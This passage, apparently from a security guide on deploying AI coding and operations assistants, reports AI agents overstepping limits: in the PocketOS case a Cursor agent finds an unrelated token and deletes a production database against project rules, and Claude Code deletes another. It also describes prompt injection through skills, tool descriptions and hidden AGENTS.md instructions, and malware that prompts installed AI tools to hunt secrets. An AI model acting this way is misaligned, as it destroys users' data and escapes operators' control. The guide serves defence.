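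The added code was meant to instruct Amazon Q's own command-line tool to do the deleting. The extension had nearly one million installs, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that the code had changed no customer's systems. According to SC Media, the intruder told the news site 404 Media that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning. On either account, customers escaped harm because the attacker's code was defective, not because of any control at AWS. A token that could only read the repository would have prevented the commit, and a person comparing the release with the previous one might have noticed the added code.

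A month later, attackers targeted Nx, a set of tools for building large code repositories, and misused AI tools that developers had already installed. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, explains that one of the project's workflows checked pull request titles and ran with elevated access. At this stage, which involved no AI, the attackers put shell commands in a title and the workflow ran them.

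The commands extracted a GitHub token that had write access to the repository because Nx still used an old default setting. In February 2023, GitHub had made such tokens read-only by default for new repositories but had not changed the setting for existing repositories. The attackers used the token to run a modified copy of the publishing workflow and steal the project's npm token. They then published altered versions of several Nx packages.

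Installing one of these versions also ran a script that searched the machine for passwords and keys. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* adds that if the script found the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, it prompted them to do the search. An attacker can therefore exploit an assistant that can read all of its user's files, even without sending it a hostile issue.

The altered packages were available for four hours. Nx has about 6 million installs a week, an average of about 140,000 every four hours, though many of these would have used older, clean versions. BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked data. The attackers then used stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public, according to TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading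 to Credentials Leak*.

Removing the packages limited the number of victims. Nx could quickly tell the releases were fake because they lacked provenance, a signed record of which workflow built a package from which code. But npm doesn't require that record, so it installed them anyway.

### The Nx Console attack in 2026

In May 2026, Nx suffered another attack, with much larger consequences. It began at TanStack, a maker of web-development packages, where attackers combined an unsafe pull-request workflow with cache tampering. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. These versions came from TanStack's real release process and had valid provenance, so a provenance check would not have exposed them.

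Hsu's *Postmortem* describes how an Nx contributor installed one of these versions 77 minutes after it was published. The malware took the contributor's GitHub token and was using it within 74 seconds. A week later, on 18 May, the attackers published an altered version of Nx Console, an editor extension, under the contributor's name. It collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys. Nx Console isn't an AI assistant, but it runs with the developer's permissions in the same editors, including Cursor.

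It's not clear how many people this affected. Microsoft's marketplace counted 28 installs, but that figure may leave out automatic updates. Nx's own data showed about 6,000 activations. The extension has more than 2.2 million installs in all.

*Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that GitHub lost about 3,800 internal repositories the same week, after a poisoned editor extension compromised an employee's device. GitHub didn't name the extension, but *GitHub internal repositories breached* (Sophos, 2026) cites reporting that it was Nx Console. If so, a few dozen minutes were enough for the attack to reach GitHub.

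Microsoft's marketplace limited the damage by emailing publishers about every upload. A maintainer who wasn't expecting an upload removed the extension 11 minutes after the email arrived. Open VSX, the other marketplace, sends no such email, and the altered version stayed there for about 36 minutes. Nx had no monitoring that would have detected the attack, although the stolen account had been deleting workflow records a week earlier.

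Attackers were still targeting pipelines in late 2026. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports an attack that ran in at least 1,806 repositories. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, describes a malicious workflow in repositories including some of Uber's. Hijacked accounts are a particular problem for defences that trust text or code because a known contributor submitted it.

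### Skills and the deleted production table

Companies extend their assistants with add-ons that get far less scrutiny than software packages. One kind of add-on, a skill, is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant loads for a particular kind of task. In August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, republished a demonstration of what a harmful skill can do.

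*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a developer who asks Cursor to implement the fix in a ticket from Linear, an issue tracker. Cursor loads a skill called ticket-work, which is supposed to standardise how it reads and closes tickets. The skill also contains an instruction to delete a database table of insurance claims. A few steps later, Cursor uses its database connection to delete the table.

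Cursor gave the skill the same trust as the developer's request because both were text in the model's input. The task required a code change but no deletion of data. Eve Security, a company that sells protection for assistants, staged the demonstration, and Migdal reports neither the model nor how often the attack worked. The demonstration shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

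Migdal recommends a proxy that examines each operation and judges whether it fits the task. He argues that database permissions can't solve the problem because a database can't detect whether a person or a model is using an account. Permissions can prevent deletions without that information, since an account that lacks permission to delete tables can't delete them, whoever is using it. A developer fixing code rarely needs to delete a production table, though someone who needs to repair production data has to use a separate account. A proxy could still help with requests that the account permits.

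### Tool servers and instruction files

A tool server sends the assistant a description of each of its functions, which the model uses to determine when to call them. These descriptions are also part of the model's input, so whoever writes them can include instructions to the model. For example, the description of a weather lookup function might contain an instruction to include the contents of a settings file in every request. The function's code could be harmless, in which case a scanner that inspects only code would miss the instruction.

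There is little good evidence on how common this is. In a reader's comment on Khachatryan's *AI Agents in CI/CD*, Truong Bui of MCPSafe writes that the company scanned 508 public tool servers and found possible attacks of this kind in 18% of them. MCPSafe has a commercial interest in the subject, and the comment doesn't include the method or the number of descriptions that were deliberately hostile.

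Descriptions can also change after a company has approved them. If the tool server runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can rewrite a description at any time, and so can anyone who breaks in. If it runs on the company's machines but the settings don't name the exact version to use, the next restart may install a newer version.

Instruction files in the repository pose a similar risk. Many coding assistants look for a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and treat it as standing guidance for working in the project. Khachatryan, citing the security company Socket, describes TrapDoor, a May 2026 campaign that hid instructions in such files using characters that models read but people cannot see. The attackers distributed 34 malicious packages and stole keys and access tokens.

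Other project files can run commands without going through the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q. If a developer opened a malicious project and clicked to trust it, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. An earlier AWS bulletin (2025) describes how injected instructions could make Kiro, its coding editor, run an attacker's code through tool-server settings files without asking the user. McKerchar's rule that only a person may approve changes to an assistant's tools should therefore also cover these files.

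Pull requests can include changes to any of these files. If an assistant reviews outside contributions and loads its instruction file from the proposed version of the code, a stranger could add a line telling it to approve everything. The review workflow should load its instructions from the main branch and treat the proposed file as part of the text under review.

An extension can carry an assistant's name and still be malicious. Arghire (2026) reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* that an attacker published a malicious extension for Claude Code on Cursor's marketplace. The extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection that would let the attacker control the machine.

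### Separating jobs by whose text they read

Suppose the online shop publishes its payment plug-in in a public repository. It wants one assistant to sort issues and another to fix bugs. The shop should divide the work so that no job both reads unreviewed public text and holds anything worth stealing.

| Job | What it reads | What it may use | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue triage | Issues from anyone | Read access to code and issues; no shell | A category from a fixed list |
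| Tests of outside changes | Code from anyone | A temporary machine and a read-only token | Pass or fail, with a log |
| Bug fixing | Issues that a maintainer has selected | Write access to a working branch | A draft pull request |
| Release | Merged code only | The publishing credential | A package, once a second person approves |

The triage assistant can't apply a label itself with a read-only token. A short script with no model in it can apply it in a separate job, after checking that the category is on the list. This takes some setup work, and the assistant can no longer reply to people who report bugs. If the shop wants replies, a maintainer can post them from a draft.

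Separate workflows are also slower, Khachatryan notes, because one has to finish before another can use its results. GitHub's change to the cache has a similar drawback, because a few workflows that outsiders can start no longer save files for reuse, so the project needs another workflow to do it. Release jobs should not use the shared cache. That adds a few minutes to each release, but Khan considers the delay worthwhile to know what the release contains.

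The tests have to run strangers' code, so they need a machine that the shop can throw away afterwards. The shop should use the ordinary pull-request trigger, which GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) recommends for workflows that need no secrets. The shop would lose any test that depends on a private service, such as a trial payment through its bank, but a maintainer could run those tests after reading the change.

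Since June 2026, GitHub's standard tool for downloading code into a workflow has helped prevent the most common mistake by refusing to fetch outsiders' pull requests in jobs with elevated access, unless the project opts out. The protection doesn't cover workflows that start when someone comments on an issue, or scripts that download the code by other means, so teams still have to read their own workflow files. They should also check the default token setting in any repository created before February 2023.

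It is hard to keep every secret out of the triage job because the assistant needs a key to call its model. In Cline's workflow, this key was the only secret directly exposed. The shop can keep the key in a separate service that forwards requests to the model, but then it has to run one more program. A simpler option is to use a key that works only for this job and has a low monthly spending limit. Someone who stole that key could spend up to the limit but could not use it to release software.

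Even when a maintainer chooses the issue, the bug-fixing assistant still reads text written by a stranger. The maintainer may have missed hidden text or a plausible suggestion to add an unfamiliar package. Selecting issues reduces the number of attempted attacks that reach the assistant, but it delays every outside report. The shop should treat the resulting pull request as carefully as one from a stranger.

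### Pinning and delaying add-ons

Pinning means naming the exact version of an add-on, preferably by a hash of its contents, so that it can't change unless the company decides to update it. The company can pin packages, editor extensions, workflow components and locally run tool servers. It should copy skills into its own repository and review them like code. For a tool server hosted by a supplier, the company can save the approved tool descriptions and have the program that runs the assistant reject any that differ. Even a legitimate change to a description then blocks the tool until someone reviews it.

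Pinned software also doesn't receive fixes automatically. When GitHub extended its safer download tool to older versions in July 2026, workflows that followed a general version number received the protection automatically, but those pinned to an exact version didn't. The shop therefore needs someone to review updates regularly, perhaps for an hour or two a week.

The shop can reduce its risk further by waiting before it adopts a new release. The altered Cline release was available for eight hours, the Nx packages for four, and the Nx Console extension for less than one. A three-day wait would have avoided all three, and Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, now waits that long by default. Avoiding the altered version of Amazon Q would have taken a longer wait, of about a week, because it came out on 17 July, according to TechRadar, and AWS announced the fix six days later.

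Waiting works only if someone discovers the problem in the meantime. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a critic who called the delay the "lowest tech solution" for a company with GitHub's resources. Another developer replied that a delay gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on recognising each new disguise. The shorter cases support the second view. The main drawback of waiting is a week's exposure to flaws that a new release fixes, so the shop needs a way to approve urgent security fixes sooner.

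The company also has to check that the delay is working. The project where the Nx contributor installed the TanStack package had a seven-day wait in its settings, but its package installer was an older version that didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning. An engineer can test the delay in a few minutes by trying to install a package version published that day.

Blocking packages from running scripts during installation also helps, because the altered Nx and Cline releases relied on such scripts. Version 12 of npm's installer blocks them by default. Some legitimate packages need these scripts, so builds that use those packages will break after the upgrade unless someone checks for them first.

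### Human review before merging and release

A person should read every change from the bug-fixing assistant before it enters the main code. The reviewer needs a tool that shows invisible characters and should check most carefully any changes to workflows, instruction files, tool-server settings and the list of outside packages. The shop can require a named owner to approve changes to these files. If the assistant opens 40 pull requests a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, engineers will spend ten hours a week on reviews.

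That workload puts pressure on reviewers to skim. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as AI increased the number of changes, and Khachatryan warns that approvals can become a formality. Limiting how many pull requests an assistant may have open at once would keep the work manageable, but a company would lose some of the extra output it bought the assistant for.

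Reviewing code before merging doesn't protect a release if a stolen token can publish without review. Nx already required owners to approve every pull request in August 2025, but the attackers bypassed that process. Nx and Cline have since replaced long-lived npm tokens with trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release only from an approved workflow. This is better but can still fail. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw in the system itself, and the TanStack attackers published through a trusted workflow they had taken over.

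The release therefore needs its own approval from someone other than the person who started it. Nx extended this rule to Nx Console after the May attack. GitHub can enforce it by withholding the publishing credential from the job until the second person approves. Neither a hijacked account nor an assistant can then publish alone. The rule is hard to follow for a project with one maintainer, who has nobody to ask, and on a larger team it can delay an urgent fix at night. The shop could keep a second approver on call for urgent fixes.

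Teams also find these limits hard to maintain. Another reader of Khachatryan's article wrote that their team's read-only assistant lasted about two weeks before someone said to let it fix the problem itself. This is one anecdote, but the pressure is understandable when an assistant has found a bug and can't repair it. Letting it open draft pull requests meets most of the demand for fixes, since it can write the whole repair but can't merge or release it.

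## Giving the assistant an identity and credentials

The intruders who published fake versions of Cline and Nx used stolen tokens that worked for anyone who held them. An assistant needs tokens too, so a company has to decide whose identity the assistant uses, what its credentials permit and how long they last. Many companies are repeating mistakes that have troubled identity systems for decades. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, lists shared passwords, long-lived keys and overly broad permissions.

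### Four arrangements

Suppose Maria, an engineer at the online shop, asks the assistant to look into a slow checkout, and it restarts the checkout service. It could get access in four ways:

- through Maria's own login;
- through a service account, meant for software, that several assistants and scripts share;
- through delegated access, in which it acts for Maria and can do no more than she can;
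- through a separate identity of its own, which receives a short-lived token for each task.

| Arrangement | What an attacker gains | What the audit log shows | What breaks in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's own login | Everything Maria can reach, perhaps including email and payroll | Maria restarted checkout | The assistant stops working when she leaves |
| Shared service account | Every permission that any of its users needs, until someone replaces the key | The shared account restarted checkout | Replacing the key interrupts every program that uses it |
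| Delegated access | Whatever both Maria and the assistant may do, until the token expires | The assistant restarted checkout for Maria | Night-time alerts have no person behind them |
| Separate identity with task tokens | One task's permissions, for minutes | The assistant restarted checkout for a numbered incident | The assistant meets refusals when an investigation widens |

Companies often have the assistant use an engineer's own login because it works on the first day. But if the assistant uses Maria's login and she says she never restarted checkout, the audit log (the target system's record of who did what) can't show whether she or the assistant did it.

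A shared service account at least separates software from people, and it works when no employee is around. But it usually relies on a fixed API key, which NIST points out doesn't prove identity, since anyone who has the key can use it. The account can also become a confused deputy without an outsider being involved. If only senior engineers may change the shop's payment settings but the shared account can change them too, a junior engineer can get around the rule by asking the assistant.

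Delegated access closes that gap because the junior engineer's own limits apply. However, it works poorly for alerts. The shop could list the on-call engineer as the person behind each alert, but the log would then name someone who had requested nothing. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* adds that an assistant may act for several people in one task. The company then has to decide whose limits apply.

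A separate identity suits alerts, and Google already gives each of its assistants one. But it is hard to predict what access a task will need. Few people would have thought to include the GitHub machine in a token for the Zenchef fault. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, but doesn't offer an answer. The assistant could ask an engineer whenever it needs more access, but NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. One compromise is a token that lets the assistant read widely but change very little, provided the shop has closed the routes through which data could leave.

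Most operations teams will need both delegated access for engineers' requests and a separate identity for alerts. Neither helps if the product's own permission checks are faulty, as with the authorisation flaws in Azure SRE Agent.

### Token exchange, step by step

Delegated access usually depends on token exchange, which became an internet standard in 2020. It extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets one program use another on someone's behalf without their password. When Maria asks for the restart, the exchange works like this:

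1. Maria signs in through the shop's identity provider, the system that checks staff logins. The program that runs the assistant receives a token for her. The model doesn't need to see it.
2. The program sends the identity provider Maria's token and a second token that proves the program's own identity. It also names the target system and the operations it wants.
3. The provider checks both tokens against the shop's policy and issues a new one. This token names Maria as the person and the assistant as the party acting for her. It works only on the deployment system, only for a restart, and only for 15 minutes.
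4. The program presents the new token to the deployment system, which checks the provider's signature, the scope and the expiry time.
5. The deployment system restarts checkout and records both names.

The new token should carry only permissions that Maria and the assistant both have. If Maria may delete databases and the assistant may not, the token shouldn't allow deletion. The standard leaves this to the provider's policy, so a misconfigured policy can produce a token as broad as Maria's own. Skipping the exchange and passing her original token to the tool server is worse, because the server can then use it wherever Maria could. The Model Context Protocol forbids this shortcut.

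The program also has to prove its identity in the second step. If it does that with a password in a file, the shop still has a stored password to protect. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. A local service checks facts about the program, such as which machine it runs on, then gives it a short-lived certificate.

Ordinary OAuth scopes are fixed labels, such as "write access to deployments", which may cover far more than the restart a program needs to perform. NIST describes a newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets the program request a more specific permission, such as permission to restart one service.

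Exchange gets harder when one assistant calls another, which calls a third. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says NIST treats such chains as an open question, and it tells customers who depend on them to "expect to pioneer". One proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, would carry details of the original permission along the chain, so that each assistant could pass on less permission than it received, but never more. The shop could avoid the problem more simply by not building such a chain.

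### Credential brokers

Token exchange works only if the target system accepts the resulting tokens, and many systems accept nothing but a fixed key. A credential broker can keep such a key away from the assistant. It is a separate program that holds secrets and uses them on the assistant's behalf. Suppose the shop's hosting company accepts only a fixed key:

1. The model writes a request to restart checkout. The request contains no key.
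2. The surrounding program passes the request to the broker and proves its own identity.
3. The broker checks its rules. May this assistant restart this service, and is an incident open?
4. The broker takes the key from an encrypted store, adds it to the request, and sends the request to the hosting company's address.
5. The hosting company restarts checkout and replies. The broker strips any secrets from the reply and returns the rest.

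The key travels only between the broker and the hosting company. The model never receives it as text, so no planted instruction can make the model repeat it in a ticket or a web address.

The broker must take the hosting company's address from its own settings. If the assistant could choose the address, a planted log line could trick it into having the broker send the key to an attacker. The broker also has to run where the assistant can't read its files or memory. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's paper, proposes three containers for coding assistants: one for the untrusted assistant, one for the broker and one for the program that carries out privileged work. The design has no results yet.

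A broker can also restrict what the assistant does with a broad key, for example by allowing only restarts even if the hosting company's key permits everything. Somebody has to write and maintain those rules, and an assistant that depends on the broker is useless when the broker is down, possibly during the outage the shop wants it to investigate. The broker is also an attractive target for attackers because it holds every key. And if a planted log line leads the assistant to request a permitted restart, the broker will carry it out.

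### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account of how a coding assistant deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The assistant was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) when it found that two credentials didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

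The assistant needed a token to make the deletion, so it searched for one and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains for its services, and didn't know that it also permitted every other operation, including deletion. The assistant sent one request, and Railway's API deleted the volume within nine seconds without requiring confirmation. This erased the production database stored on the volume, along with its backups.

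The project's rules prohibited the assistant from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, because the model writes it after the event to answer a question, though this explanation does fit the facts.

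On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. But according to Crane, PocketOS was already running on the old backup when, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. The complete outage was therefore probably shorter than 30 hours, while the disruption lasted longer.

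Railway recovered the data. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all of its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports an apparently full restoration. Some later coverage still mentions gaps, which seem to date from the period when the customer was running on the old backup.

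Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". A spokesperson later gave a less apologetic account in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026). She blamed both a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and an old part of the API that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. She said much of the wait for help occurred because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the case. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers could now undo such deletions within 48 hours.

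Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. Chandler repeats the accusation but includes no reply from Cursor, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* doesn't include one either.

### Which credential rule would have prevented it

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, which work in a single workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He admits that the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious.

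Crane's argument is more convincing, although "root" is an overstatement. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, but he mentions no ordinary token that is limited in which operations it can perform. Railway's OAuth option has finer permissions, but it is for outside applications. A token for managing live web domains would presumably have needed access to production. If it could perform any operation there, it could still have deleted the production volume.

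| Rule | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| A separate identity for the assistant | Not alone, since the assistant used a token it found |
| A token for staging only | Yes, but the token probably couldn't have managed live domains |
| A token for domain operations only | Yes |
| A 15-minute lifetime | Almost certainly, since the token was left over from other work |
| A broker holding the token | Yes, if its rules allowed only domain changes |

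Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, quoted in ITPro, recommends giving each agent its own account, minimal permissions and a real-time audit trail. This is good advice, but the assistant at PocketOS could have picked up the stray token even if its own account had been perfectly restricted.

The most reliable rule is to keep tokens out of any file the assistant can open, because a customer can do this without waiting for the hosting company to offer better scopes. For PocketOS, this would have meant storing the domain token in a broker, or creating one when needed and deleting it afterwards. Railway now promotes its own tool server, which issues short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. An assistant can still do harm with a function it is supposed to have, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of functions makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue".

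This rule can't prevent cases like one from March that Chandler describes. Alexey Grigorev, a developer, used Claude Code to build a website on infrastructure shared with his company's course platform. While trying to remove some duplicates it had created, the assistant also deleted the platform's production database. Grigorev had let it run the infrastructure commands, so it didn't need to find a stray token. A separate cloud account for the new site would have kept the course database out of the assistant's reach.

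### A 24-hour token and a 15-minute token

Suppose the shop runs 30 services in one cloud account and an attacker copies a token as soon as it is issued. The table shows the number of services the token can reach multiplied by the number of hours it lasts.

| Lifetime | All 30 services | Checkout only |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 720 service-hours | 24 service-hours |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 service-hours | 0.25 service-hours |

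Shortening the token's lifetime from 24 hours to 15 minutes cuts the window 96-fold. The narrower scope cuts the reach 30-fold, so together they cut the exposure 2,880-fold. The lifetime ratio is the same if the theft happens at a random moment, when on average half the lifetime remains, which is 12 hours for the longer-lived token and seven and a half minutes for the other.

These figures measure opportunity, and the risk doesn't fall in proportion because it also depends on how quickly a thief uses the token. Suppose the assistant accidentally prints a fresh token in a build log. If an attacker reads the log an hour later, a 24-hour token still works but a 15-minute one doesn't. After two days, both have expired. If a program watching the log uses the token within a minute, both work. The shorter lifetime therefore helps only against thieves who take between 15 minutes and a day to use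 the token.

A narrow scope helps against all of them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would have left time for a hundred such deletions. A token for checkout alone can't be used on the other 29 services, however fast the thief acts, though it may still be enough to take checkout offline. Limiting the permitted operations also helps, because permission to restart checkout is much less dangerous than permission to delete it.

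Short token lifetimes also mean more renewals. Covering a two-hour outage takes at least eight 15-minute tokens, and a failed renewal could interrupt a repair. Most programs renew tokens automatically, often with a longer-lived secret called a refresh token. Anyone who steals the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, which cancels most of the benefit of short lifetimes. The shop should keep refresh tokens in the broker, which should stop renewing access when the incident closes.

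None of these measures helps if someone misleads the assistant while its token is valid. An attacker using AIOpsDoom can trigger the alert that starts the assistant. If the organization issues a token for each alert, the assistant will have a fresh one when it reads the text the attacker planted. The attacker doesn't need to steal the token, because the assistant itself makes the request before the token expires.

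Sender-constrained tokens, which NIST recommends as protection against theft, have the same limit. With one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a program signs each request with a private key, and a copied token is useless without that key. An assistant that has accepted a false diagnosis still has both the token and the key, so its request passes. The shop then depends on the token's scope and on gates that examine the action itself.

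### Secrets that the assistant leaks

An assistant can also expose credentials without any attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November on a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

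The variables were presumably environment variables, named values that an operating system passes to the programs it starts. Developers often put passwords there to keep them out of the code. Printing the whole list is a common way to find out why a program can't locate its settings, so an assistant may well try it.

Once an assistant prints a password, the password becomes part of the model's input. The surrounding program normally resends it to the model's provider with each later request and may save it in the session history. The assistant could also quote it in a ticket or a pull request. Deleting the visible message leaves the other copies in place, so the company has to replace the password.

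Telling the assistant to be more careful does little good, because the warning usually disappears when the session ends. Udinmwen's article makes a similar complaint, that these assistants lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings. The shop can do more by changing what the assistant is able to read:

- start its process with only the variables it needs, and no passwords among them;
- give it a function that lists the names of settings and whether each has a value, but hides the values;
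- scan the output of every command for secrets before the model receives it.

Scanning is the weakest of the three. Software can recognise a cloud key by its fixed format, but a password made of ordinary words looks like any other text. A broker reduces the problem because the machine has fewer secrets to print, but a permitted request for a service's full configuration can still return passwords.

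People can put secrets into the conversation too. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets a tool server ask the user for more information partway through a task. NIST warns that a server could use this to request the user's password, although the protocol's rules discourage using it for sensitive information. A tired engineer might well type in a password during an outage. The organization should tell staff never to enter passwords in the conversation, and should provide a separate login page for when a tool needs access.

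### Tokens held by a supplier

A company that keeps its own machines free of secrets may still have given tokens to suppliers. In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies using tokens held by Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant for business websites. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

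The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the attackers had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that they used these tokens to export data from Salesforce between 8 August and at least 18 August. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

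The attackers presented genuine tokens, so Salesforce responded to their requests as it would have to Drift's. They didn't have to mislead the chat assistant or break into Salesforce. They then searched the stolen records for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords that people had pasted into support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the data stolen from it and replaced them all.

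An operations assistant hosted by its vendor creates the same exposure, often with more dangerous permissions. If the online shop connects one to its repositories and cloud account, the vendor may hold tokens that can change code or restart services. The shop's broker can't protect tokens stored in the vendor's database, and 15-minute access tokens don't help much if the vendor also stores the refresh tokens.

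The shop can still limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials. Okta, an identity company, reported that attackers tried a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This control is easy to set up if the vendor publishes a fixed list of addresses. It wouldn't stop someone working from inside the vendor's systems.

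Better still, the vendor can avoid holding any long-lived secret. The large cloud providers let a vendor's program prove its identity for each session and receive a temporary token. An intruder who copied the vendor's database would then find no long-lived token for the shop, although one who controlled the running program could still request temporary ones. The shop should also list every supplier that holds a token, with instructions for revoking each token, and practise revoking them. Drift's customers had to find out quickly what else they had connected to it.

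### Official work on agent identity

No US government standard yet covers identity for AI agents in full, but NIST has a project on the subject at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example systems. In a concept paper open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed adapting existing standards instead of creating new ones. The project may demonstrate assistants that develop and deploy software. Its first phase excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

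The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on NIST's next steps. NIST answered some of them in its August post and published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. By mid-November, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE had published a summary of the comments and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The planned practice guide, with worked examples from commercial products, had not appeared.

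General guidance on tokens is more developed. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the guidelines' recommendations on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. The guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers, but much of the guidance should also apply to an assistant's tokens.

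The government has the same problem in its own systems. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the official Doug Cossa said in August that agencies had no unified way to establish an AI agent's identity. Industry groups are writing guidance. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published in March, sets out core principles for agent identity.

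Several readers of NIST's August post doubted that identity standards would be enough. One commented that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that each authorisation can be valid even as the assistant drifts from the task originally approved. The PocketOS assistant had drifted in this way before it looked for a token. NIST also warns that an agent with tightly limited permissions may still find stray credentials and use them to gain more access.

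A company doesn't have to wait for the practice guide, because commercial products already support OAuth, token exchange and SPIFFE. NIST advises comparing current identity practices with existing standards before deploying agents widely. For the shop, that means finding its oldest and broadest keys first and replacing them before the assistant gets access to the machines that hold them.

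## Choosing where the assistant runs and what it can reach

The assistant at PocketOS could delete the database because it could open a file containing a token and contact the hosting company. Both abilities depended on where it was running. A company can run an assistant on an engineer's computer, in its own cluster (a group of servers that it manages as one), or as a service on a provider's machines.

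### Engineer's computer, own cluster or provider's service

Running the assistant on an engineer's computer takes the least setup. The assistant normally has the engineer's permissions, so it can open saved passwords, cloud keys and unrelated projects. The altered Nx packages of August 2025 exploited this access by prompting installed assistants to search for secrets. A laptop is also a poor choice for operations work, because the assistant can't investigate night-time alerts when the engineer has closed the lid.

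If the online shop ran the assistant in its own cluster, it could decide what the assistant can reach and keep the transcripts, which record what the assistant read, wrote and ran. But it would have to build much of the protection itself. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that OpenClaw, which companies are trying out on their own machines, has limited built-in security controls. The shop should also keep the assistant off the servers that run its website, because otherwise an outage that stops checkout could stop the assistant too.

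Ready-made components can contain flaws. Microsoft's *INTERN(al) MSRC variant hunting* (2025) describes flaws in sample tool servers that Microsoft published for developers to copy. If an employee clicked a malicious link, an attacker could access the tool server as that employee. Any company that built on a sample would have had to fix its own copy.

When the assistant is a provider's service, the provider does this work. It may also have a strong interest in doing it well because it uses the product itself. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 of the company's internal services use the product. But one flaw in the service can expose many customers, who can't inspect or repair it.

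| Where it runs | What it can reach unless someone blocks it | Who repairs a flaw | Who holds the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's computer | Everything the engineer can open | The engineer, by updating | The engineer |
| Own cluster | Other services on the internal network | The company | The company |
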